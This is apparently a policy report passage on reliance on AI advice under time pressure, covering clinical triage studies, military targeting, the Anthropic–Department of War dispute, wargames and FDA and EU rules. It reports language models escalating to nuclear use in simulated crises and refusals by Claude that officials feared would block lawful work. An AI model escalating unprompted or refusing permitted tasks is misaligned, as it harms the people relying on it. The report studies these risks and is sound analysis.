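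The results are still relevant to generative models because they show that hurried staff can benefit from advice they have little time to examine. But the tool had a narrow task, used the same inputs for every patient and estimated outcomes that the hospital could later check. A language model that interprets a patient's own words has none of these advantages by default, so a hospital could not assume it would produce the same benefit.

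### When people ignore correct advice

Distrust can also harm patients. In the skin disease study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians did not adopt the model's answer in 61 of the 171 cases where only the model was right. They abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where only they were right. They therefore missed out on correct advice more often than they were misled by wrong advice, although this depends on how often the model is right.

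*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar problem in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, who randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either the usual reference sources alone or those sources plus the language model GPT-4. Physicians had an hour for up to six cases. Those with the model had a median score of 76% and averaged 519 seconds per case, compared with 74% and 565 seconds for those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians without it, so the physicians who used it missed most of its potential benefit.

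*AI Consilium* reports a later trial on treatment decisions in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but needed more time. Using advice well may require comparing and checking that people don't have time for in an emergency. If so, a hospital that buys a model to save time may get only part of the accuracy gain seen in the trial.

*AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on a two-month study of nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals. Researchers compared a machine-learning model's predictions of which patients would need admission with those of more than 500 nurses. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy.

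Predicting admission is a narrower task than triage, and an average over 50,000 visits is a poor guide to the rare case in which a nurse notices grey skin or a strange way of speaking. Still, the finding means a hospital should not count every disagreement with a model as a successful human check. To find out whether staff trust the model too much or too little, the hospital would need to record the nurse's first rating, the model's rating, the final rating and the patient's outcome.

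### Loss of skill

People can reject wrong advice only if they can still do the task themselves. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation erodes the skills operators need when the automation fails. A nurse who accepts the model's rating for most headaches gets less practice asking the questions that reveal a bleed.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking AI use to weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and loss of skill. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That evidence is early and comes from a very different task, and a change in brain activity does not measure how well someone would assess a patient.

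There is better evidence that experience helps people resist wrong advice, though experienced people still sometimes follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which helped build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

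| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating after a correct suggestion | Correct rating after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the groups were almost equally accurate despite their difference in skill. In the tumour cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, more experienced experts also depended less on the AI. Both studies compare different people at one point in time, so they do not show that using AI made anyone less skilled. But they suggest that a loss of skill would be hard to notice while the model was right.

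To check whether nurses are losing skill, a hospital could hide the model's rating for a small random sample of patients and track the accuracy of the nurses' own ratings over several years. This would also give nurses regular practice. Patients in the sample could be harmed if the model would have rated them more accurately, so the hospital could have software reveal the model's rating whenever it was much more urgent than the nurse's.

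## Military targeting and air defence

Officers who choose targets, or decide whether to fire at an approaching aircraft, often never learn whether they were right. A hospital, by contrast, can check its nurses' ratings later because most patients eventually get a diagnosis. Officers also face opponents who try to deceive them, and software can now suggest targets faster than staff can check them.

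In 2026 the United States used a generative model on a large scale in a war, against Iran, apparently for the first time. Court records confirm that the American military uses the model, and press reports, based mostly on unnamed sources, describe what the model did. Neither the records nor the reports show how often the model's suggestions were wrong.

### Deception and unconfirmed outcomes

An enemy commander hides a missile launcher on purpose and may park a dummy in the open, whereas a patient may simply forget to mention a symptom. In war, the opponent can deliberately make the data a model receives differ from the data it learned from. Such differences can cause errors even without deception. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learns to find flooded buildings in images of Houston and may do badly in Germany, where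 the landscape differs.

Suppose that 10% of the vehicles a drone photographs are launchers. A model looks for a heat pattern that 90% of launchers show, along with 5% of other vehicles. When it finds the pattern, the chance that the vehicle is a launcher is

P(launcher | pattern) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67%

The enemy then puts heaters in old lorries until half of the other vehicles show the pattern too. The chance that a vehicle with the pattern is a launcher falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or 17%, but a model calibrated on the earlier images would still output 67%. More images of real launchers wouldn't correct the error, because only the lorries have changed.

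Written evidence can be just as hard to interpret. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings recalls an Iraqi plant that American forces bombed in 1991. A sign in front identified it in English as a baby milk factory. The United States said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons. A language model could read the sign but could not tell from the words alone whether they were true.

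People still disagree about what the plant made, so nobody can score the decision to bomb it as right or wrong. A strike may destroy the evidence, and analysts rarely learn much about the targets they rejected. Calibration and conformal prediction need past cases with known answers, which are scarce in targeting. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, other than physics-based ones, have been adequately validated. Commanders still receive inadequately validated models as aids to thinking.

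Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect records. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting an enemy's next move to predicting an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors. The opponent may not have decided yet, or may change their choice after learning that someone has predicted it.

### The arithmetic of review

If ten analysts work eight hours each and a system gives them 1,000 recommendations, the time for each recommendation is

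t = (10 × 8 × 3,600) / 1,000 = 288 seconds

The ten analysts have just under five minutes for each recommendation if they take no breaks. If a second analyst has to confirm each one, each of the two has 144 seconds. Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes, because someone has to find a recent image, look for civilians nearby and ask where the intelligence came from. The ten analysts could then check 240 recommendations, and checking every recommendation would take 42 people.

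The average also leaves out waiting time. If all 1,000 recommendations arrive at the start of the shift, reviewers reach the 500th about four hours later, when a mobile launcher may have moved and a family may have returned to a house.

Hurried review lets more errors through. If 5% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and analysts catch 80% of those errors, 10 bad targets remain on the list. If haste means they catch only 40%, 30 remain. These rates are invented, since no public study has measured how many bad targets analysts catch in five minutes.

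The figure of 1,000 targets in a day is realistic. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. After the first day, the average was roughly 410 a day, which would give the same ten analysts almost 12 minutes for each target.

But these are targets that were struck, and planners probably chose many of them before the war, when they had more time. The number of people who reviewed them is not public either. According to O'Connor, former officials say the systems mostly worked as programmed, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

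### Two accidents before generative models

Military crews had trouble checking computer output long before language models existed. Official inquiries examined the following two accidents in unusual detail, though neither involved a generative model.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The flight lasted about seven minutes, and the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official American investigation, which was published that year.

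Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter, was sending a military identification code, and was descending towards the ship. The ship's recordings show that it was climbing and sending a civilian code. An operator had probably picked up the military code from a different aircraft that was still on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

The large screens in front of the captain showed the aircraft's position and course but not its altitude. To see whether it was climbing, someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller display. Fogarty concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack may have led the crew to distort correct data. His inquiry was American and had an interest in how it described an American ship, and critics later disputed other parts of its account. However, the recorded altitude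 and code contradict the crew, which makes that part of the account more credible.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. According to findings the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew saw a threat coming towards them. The crew, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire, sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer and got no reply.

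The computer's definition of such a missile covered types from all over the world, but the display did not show how broad it was. The inquiry thought the definition should have covered only the threat from Iraq. The battery also lacked the data links that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. The crew had been trained mainly to recognise threats, with little training on false alarms.

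The US Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's record in 2005. It described the operating procedure as largely automatic and found that the crews had learnt to trust the software. It also pointed out that real threats were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have given about four false warnings and nine real ones, so almost a third would have been wrong.

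The Vincennes crew would have done better to follow the recorded data, and the Patriot crew to reject the computer's classification. A general instruction to trust machines less would therefore have helped only the Patriot crew. Both crews needed a quick way to find the one fact that contradicted what they believed. A generative model might not have supplied it. If it had summarised the conversation aboard the Vincennes, it could have repeated the crew's mistaken reports that the aircraft was descending.

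### Reports from Gaza

In the years before the war with Iran, much of the debate about automated targeting concerned predictive systems used in Gaza. These systems reportedly score people or match records and do not generate text.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on software called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people. According to the officers, staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was male, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Another system, the Gospel, reportedly recommended buildings as targets.

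The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and its own directives.

Outsiders cannot fully check either account. If the officers' description is right, analysts had about 20 seconds, compared with 288 in the example above. A commander could have ordered longer reviews and accepted fewer targets, so software alone does not explain why the reviews were so short.

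### Generative models in American operations

The firmest evidence about generative models comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

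An appeals court went slightly further in April, stating in an order that the Department of War began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). That phrase could cover anything from translating documents to choosing targets.

Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* account, based on unnamed sources, that Claude is part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that analyses satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. Before the attack on Iran, the combined system reportedly suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also helped analyse the results of strikes, so an error that produced a bad suggestion could carry over into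 the assessment of the strike.

The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports, citing the *Guardian*, that Palantir's system also recommends weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance, and evaluates the legal grounds for a strike. Commanders could therefore get the target, the weapon and the legal argument from one system. Agreement among the three would give a reviewer little independent evidence that the target was right.

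These accounts do not separate Claude's work from that of Maven's other software, and the difference affects what a reviewer should check. Conventional software can calculate coordinates from an image, and a reviewer can measure its error. If a language model wrote the legal reasons, they could be sound without revealing why the target was on the list.

In June a senior Pentagon official claimed that the US had used xAI's model Grok in its attacks on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). The claim does not establish what Grok was used for. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that, according to Anthropic, an adversary linked to Iran used Claude to try to target American naval forces.

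Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities* reports that the Pentagon maintains people remain in the loop for lethal decisions. American policy also calls for human judgement over the use of force. But a person counts as in the loop whether they spend 20 seconds or an hour on a target.

Early in the war, a missile hit a school in southern Iran, apparently close to a military barracks. State media said it killed 165 people, but The Decoder notes that nobody had independently verified the figure. The American military said it was looking into the reports. The Decoder gives no evidence that a model selected the school or the barracks, so the strike cannot count as a known failure of generative AI.

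### The dispute over Claude

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its limits on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic kept the second ban because it believed that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be.

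The department objected to a private company limiting military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said in a court declaration that officials would have had to call Anthropic "in real time" to get an exception. That call could take longer than a crew has to stop a missile. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

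On 27 February 2026, hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Department of War and some other agencies six months to phase them out, so the military kept using them during the war. In early March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

Both Anthropic and the department pointed to the unpredictability of an opaque model. Anthropic was concerned that Claude would act wrongly, while the department feared that Claude would refuse to act, or that Anthropic would disable or alter it during an operation. A refusal is a form of abstention, and during an attack it could lead to as many deaths as a wrong answer.

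Michael's memorandum described Claude as a "black box" that could contain hidden biases. At a hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them like hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That argument would also apply to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model.

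Some of the department's fears had little technical basis. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and cannot change or shut down a model once the department is using it. The company therefore had no technical way to enforce its two bans. Before each new model goes into use, the department and cloud providers test it on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with human answers.

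The courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a separate supply chain law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court read this law as not requiring hostile intent. The department's reasonable fear of a refusal during operations was enough.

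Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was probably the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the district court describes. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which has stricter limits than Claude Gov, the military version, so the incident is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in combat.

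On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The rulings concern the government's powers and motives, and neither court tested how accurately Claude helps to select targets.

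### Language models in wargames

Because there is so little public data from real operations, researchers have tested language models in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model play eight invented countries at once. Each country chose its moves from a list that ran from peace talks to nuclear attack. They repeated the game with five models and three starting situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

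All five models escalated in some games, often at moments that were hard to predict. A few games ended in nuclear attacks. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. A military would be unlikely to use that version. The experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of GPT models simulating the same kinds of players. The people and the models broadly agreed, but differed on particular actions. When the researchers told the models to simulate pacifists or other extreme characters, the models' choices barely changed. Military staff who used a model to simulate how different opponents would react might therefore get similar responses for all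 of them.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive in games with a deadline. In urgent decisions, a deadline in the prompt might therefore change the advice as well as the time available to check it.

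However, a model's moves in a simulated crisis may not predict the advice it would give in a real one. In the games by Rivera and Payne, the models acted as leaders and carried out their own moves, whereas a planning officer would ask a model for options and could reject them. A model may also treat an invented crisis as a story, and crises in fiction and strategy books often escalate because that makes them worth writing about. Human players also behave differently when no lives are at risk.

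Because it comes from 21 games, the 95% figure is also a poor guide to how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. Wargames are better suited to finding what changes a model's behaviour, such as a deadline or a shift in wording. A military could then test whether the same change affects the advice its own system gives to planners.

### A moratorium or faster decisions

Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues that governments should prohibit generative AI in the control of any weapon. Her ban extends to targeting and assistive tools, so it would cover the reported use of Claude in Maven. It would last until developers can predict when a model will hallucinate (produce invented content) and can test systems on realistic ranges.

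She argues that fixed rules are enough to keep a drone in level flight or send it around a set route, but that judgements in war, such as whether a factory makes milk or weapons, require reasoning from incomplete and possibly false evidence. She maintains that generative models cannot do this reliably and that their hallucinations add to the uncertainty. In her view, people cannot compensate because false information overloads them when time is short and they start to follow the system blindly.

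The experiments on hurried review support the last step, although people in some of them still did better with advice than without it. The hallucination rates she cites, 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing and 58% in legal analysis, are weaker evidence because the models and tasks are very different from current targeting systems. Much of her other evidence comes from self-driving cars, where false detections of objects caused about twice as many crashes as missed objects did. Those crashes are a useful warning about machine perception, but the cars' software does not work like a language model that ranks targets.

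A critic could also object that nobody can predict human errors in this way. The Vincennes crew misread correct data without a generative model. On this view, the right test is whether staff make fewer serious mistakes with the model than without it. But the comparison has to allow for scale, because a confused crew endangers the aircraft near one ship, while a model's consistent mistake about a type of building could appear in hundreds of recommendations on the same day.

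Supporters of military AI argue that slow decisions also kill. A crew may be killed while waiting to be certain about an incoming missile. Elbaum and Panter, quoted by Cummings, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that militaries should let AI work "without excessive human intervention when the shooting starts". An Australian defence paper quoted by Probasco and colleagues predicts that adversaries who adopt such technology will make decisions much faster.

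Speed can also save labour. A Georgetown University study of an American army corps estimated that about 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that took about 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The study appeared in 2024, so most of that gain cannot come from Claude. If the saving is real, a commander could assign some of the freed staff to check targets, perhaps increasing the ten analysts in the example to forty.

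A faster system might also make strikes more precise by comparing more sources and flagging a school next to a barracks. The public figures do not show whether this has happened. They give the number of targets struck, but not how many were correctly identified or how civilian deaths per strike compare with those in earlier wars. Steven Feldstein, a former American official who spoke to O'Connor, says leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

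The need for speed also differs between air defence and planning. In air defence, the attacker determines how long defenders have to respond, but conventional software already tracks and classifies aircraft within seconds. A language model is of little use there if it needs time to write an answer that someone then has to read. It is better suited to planning, where staff have many documents to search. But planners can often set their own pace and slow down to check, especially when the target is a fixed building.

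This weakens the argument for using generative models in urgent decisions to fire, but it does not settle whether planners should use them. Cummings acknowledges one objection to a complete ban, which is that developers cannot find every weakness in simulation. For example, until self-driving cars were on the road, nobody knew how often they would brake for objects that weren't there. She proposes building physical test ranges, because people near a target cannot reasonably be expected to bear the risk of an experiment.

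Probasco and colleagues would allow language models for a defined set of tested tasks. They worry most about all-purpose assistants that identify enemy units, suggest plans and send commands to vehicles. The conversational style of these assistants encourages people to treat them as companions and to use them for untested tasks. Wood's proposal to rely on training more than on explanations is also harder to apply to them, because a crew can learn how a single-purpose gun behaves much more easily than it can learn the behaviour of a system that accepts any request.

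## What explanation and uncertainty tools could be required

The United States regulates software for urgent medical decisions more strictly than other decision support, because clinicians have too little time to check it. The European Union classes emergency call and triage systems as high-risk, but it has postponed the main duties until December 2027 or later. Neither set of rules specifies what these systems should show a nurse who has thirty seconds to decide.

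A short, fixed display could show her what matters most, if the hospital has done the slower checks beforehand and keeps records afterwards. There is good evidence that models fail in the ways these measures address, but much less that the measures improve decisions. A regulator would therefore have to test the display as well as the model.

### The American test of independent review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, in the United States. A 2016 law exempts software for health professionals that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information, support or recommend rather than direct, and let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations.

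The FDA interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued on 29 January 2026. It holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails the last condition because a professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

The FDA illustrates this with a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against that program. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device and will oversee it.

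At a public meeting in March, an FDA official said that doctors would not have time to consider the basis of the 24-hour prediction. The official added that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails the test, according to the transcript (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has not defined when a decision is time-critical.

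Software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis is a device, but use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. The FDA accepts that a language model could fall outside device regulation. A model that gives a physician a list of possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values might do so if the physician has time to review the list. In the Boston study, o1 performed a similar task.

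Software that fails the test comes under FDA oversight, and its maker may need clearance or approval before selling it.

When developers seek the exemption for their software, the FDA recommends that the output show missing, corrupted or unexpected input values so that the professional can take them into account. Tools for urgent decisions need these warnings even more, but they cannot qualify for the exemption, and the guidance does not cover what device regulation should require them to display.

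Consumer chatbots cannot use the exemption either, because it covers only software for professionals. The FDA says that software giving medical recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, but it has separate policies of not enforcing the rules for some lower-risk products. Covington notes that the January guidance contained nothing new on health chatbots or symptom checkers, and that the FDA planned to revise one of those policies in fiscal year 2026. The guidance therefore left the regulatory status of products such as ChatGPT Health unclear, although their users have no professional on hand to review the advice.

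### The European classification and its delay

The European Union's AI Act counts AI systems as high-risk if they classify emergency calls, dispatch or prioritise emergency services, or triage emergency patients (Annex III, point 5(d)). The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of high-risk tools, including one that listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency, and one that only ranks patients in an emergency department. These tools are high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. As in the United States, they are allowed but must meet the requirements for their class.

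The draft excludes software that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords, because such software does not evaluate the call. But a transcript that omits the word "suddenly" could mislead a dispatcher as badly as a wrong classification. The Commission partly addresses this by treating several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision. This would cover transcription that feeds an automated urgency rating, but not transcription that only a dispatcher reads.

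The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, exempts a system that summarises an interview about public benefits, because the official was present and can check the summary. This reasoning has a similar weakness, since an emergency physician who was present during the consultation may have no time to check the note.

Article 13 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that create risks, the input data it needs, the human oversight measures covered by Article 14 and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs.

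These duties would help a hospital choose and set up a system. Article 13 does not expressly require the system to list the facts missing in each case or to show how it balances missed emergencies against false alarms. It also sets no limit on how long the information may take to read.

The duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by safety legislation. The National Law Review includes medical devices among those products. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's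 Chapter III, which include Article 13.

A triage system that makes clinical assessments may count as a medical device, so the AI Act's requirements could apply to it eight months later than to a tool that only ranks the queue. Medical device law would already apply to it. The amending regulation also allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where product law protects people equally well.

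### A display for the moment of decision

The invented example of the woman with the headache shows what a more specific requirement could look like. Suppose the hospital considers a missed bleed 100 times as bad as an unnecessary urgent assessment. The decision threshold is then 1/101, or about 1%. Before anyone asks how quickly her pain came on, her risk is about 2.2%, which is above the threshold, so the system recommends an urgent assessment.

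| Item | What the nurse sees | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Urgent: assess now | 1 second |
| Facts used | Headache since yesterday; pulse, blood pressure and temperature normal | 3 seconds |
| Decisive facts missing | Speed of onset not recorded | 2 seconds |
| Calibrated risk | Bleed: about 2 in 100 | 2 seconds |
| Cost ratio | Missed bleed counts as 100 false alarms | 2 seconds |
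| What would change the advice | Routine if onset was gradual | 2 seconds |

The estimated times assume four words a second, are rounded up, and total 12 seconds. A tired nurse in a noisy department could need longer.

Fixed items like these are easier to enforce than a general duty to explain, because inspectors could easily agree on whether the screen named a missing fact but would probably disagree about whether an explanation was adequate. Nias and colleagues compared pairs of raters who had scored at least five of the same responses. Average agreement was 0.12 on whether a response showed its assumptions, sources or reasoning, and 0.76 on whether someone could act on it, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

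The recommendation should state one action and when to take it. Conditional advice can leave the hardest judgement to the patient, and it was common in the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined. Two clinicians could test compliance by separately reading the same outputs and writing down what they would do next. Frequent differences would show that the recommendations were unclear.

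A list of the facts used would help a nurse notice a wrong or irrelevant fact. The model should not write this list by describing its own reasoning, because the visible answers in Linzmayer and Elhadad's tests usually did not mention a misleading assertion. A safer design would have the language model extract facts from the conversation, the nurse confirm them, and a separate program calculate the risk from the confirmed facts alone. The list would then include every fact used in the calculation. With other designs, testers could add an unlisted remark, such as the husband's comment about stress, and run the case 20 times with and without it. If the ratings shift, the list is incomplete.

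The screen should show a missing fact only if a plausible answer would change the recommendation. Speed of onset qualifies because a gradual onset would lower the woman's risk to 0.2%, which is below the threshold. This item reveals gaps that a free-text prompt hides, and it has the best evidence of need. In the study by Machcha and colleagues, the models seldom abstained when key details had been removed and abstaining was appropriate.

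A checklist written by clinicians is therefore a better source for this line than the model itself. Testers could remove a decisive fact from past records and count how often the system flags it as missing, then run the complete records and count unnecessary requests. Asking the woman and hearing her answer might add ten seconds to the two spent reading.

The risk estimate separates the probability of a bleed from how much the hospital fears missing one. Models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, so the estimate needs to be corrected against past cases before anyone sees it. The correction is hard to check for rare conditions. If 1,000 past patients had a stated risk of 1% and 10 of them turned out to have a bleed, the observed rate would equal the stated risk, but the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, a range that includes the threshold.

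If a hospital cannot show that the model's estimate is reliable, the screen should read "no validated estimate". Military staff would probably see that message for most targets, because they rarely have enough past cases with known answers to test the estimates.

Stating the cost ratio would reveal a value judgement behind the recommendation. Some models barely respond to a stated ratio, so an inspector should infer the ratio from the system's choices, as Yamin and colleagues did, and compare it with the one on the screen. A regulator might allow them to differ by up to a factor of two. The ratio is the same for every patient with the same complaint, so a department could show it once at the start of a shift and save two seconds per patient.

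The last line tells the nurse when to revise the advice, which should make it harder to settle on an early answer. It is also easy to check, because it is a prediction about the system's own behaviour. Testers add "gradual onset" to the record, run it again and see whether the recommendation becomes routine. The compliance rate is

match rate = (edits that change the advice as stated) / (edits tested)

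A model could fail this test even if its statement is medically sensible, because the models in the sequential triage study often did not improve their ratings when given new facts. This item has the least evidence of the six that it would help a nurse, and no study described here has tried it with clinicians under a time limit.

### Checks before and after the decision

Other safeguards take hours or weeks, so they have to happen away from the patient. They add little or no time to triage.

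A hospital should test a system with information withheld before using it and after each change of model, instructions or settings. It should present each case as a complete record, as a record missing one decisive fact, and in the patient's own words. This guards against buying a system that works only when someone has already gathered the facts. That risk is a serious concern because, in a trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public using generative models identified the condition far less often than the models did from prepared descriptions.

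A regulator or a group of hospitals should keep some of the cases secret, because a vendor that had them could tune its system to pass. The nurse loses no time, but clinicians have to prepare and label the cases. By the earlier calculation, showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 patients with the condition and no misses, so most hospitals would have to pool their records.

Setting the threshold locally addresses a different harm, that a vendor's default may suit another hospital's patients and staffing better than the local ones. The clinicians responsible would choose a ratio for how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral, record their reasons and fit the threshold to reviewed local cases. In the tests by Yamin and colleagues, stating such a ratio helped GPT-5-mini catch many more emergencies with little or no increase in unnecessary referrals. This result is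 encouraging, but it comes from written cases and one model. An auditor could recalculate the threshold from the hospital's data and check that the live system uses it.

Logs let people reconstruct how an error happened, which outside researchers could not do for ChatGPT Health's advice to the asthma patient. A useful log would include the exact input, the standing instructions, the model version and settings, the full output, the nurse's first rating, the final decision and the patient's later diagnosis. The vendor would also have to keep old model versions usable for a set period.

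An auditor could test a log by choosing past decisions at random and rerunning the model 20 times on the recorded data for each. If the original answer almost never appears, the log is missing something important. Software can record nearly everything without delaying anyone, although entering a first rating might take the nurse two or three seconds. Detailed logs also contain sensitive medical information, so the hospital has to restrict access to them and delete them on schedule.

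Monitoring uses the logs to detect problems that nobody notices in a single case. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes grouping errors by capability, such as summarising, instead of watching each task separately. In its hypothetical example, a hospital has three summarising tools, each of which occasionally leaves out information. Staff have to combine the errors from all three tools to see that omissions occur when the input is too long.

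Pooling reviews across three tools makes a rise in errors easier to detect. Suppose each tool normally omits a vital fact from 1% of its notes, and the rate doubles to 2%. Reviewers check 200 notes from each tool and find four omissions per tool, when they would expect two at the normal rate. Chance alone would produce at least four about 14% of the time, so one tool's result isn't enough to be sure that its rate has changed. Across all 600 notes, they find 12 omissions instead of the expected six, and chance would produce at least 12 about 2% of the time.

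Kellogg and colleagues present this as a proposal and have not tried it in a hospital. They also accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need human oversight and separate monitoring, and emergency triage is surely one of them. An error that affects only headache patients could go unnoticed in a pool of discharge summaries. A hospital could test its monitoring system by adding known errors to a copy of the data and measuring how long the system takes to flag them.

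Incident reports can help identify problems that extend beyond one hospital. Many hospitals may use the same model, so an error that looks like bad luck in one could be harming patients in all of them. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that when a weakness is found in one model, related models should be checked too, since developers often train them on similar data and customers may not know when a vendor updates one. The triage conversations support this advice, because different models made some of the same mistakes.

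The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. A report on a generative model should also include the model version and the input, with the patient's identity removed, so that other hospitals can run the case. Reports should cover near misses too, because they are more common than deaths and reveal many of the same faults. An auditor could find cases that the hospital failed to report by comparing the reports with serious under-triage in the logs. Staff can write the reports after the emergency, so the work need not delay treatment.

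### Whether disclosure would overload staff

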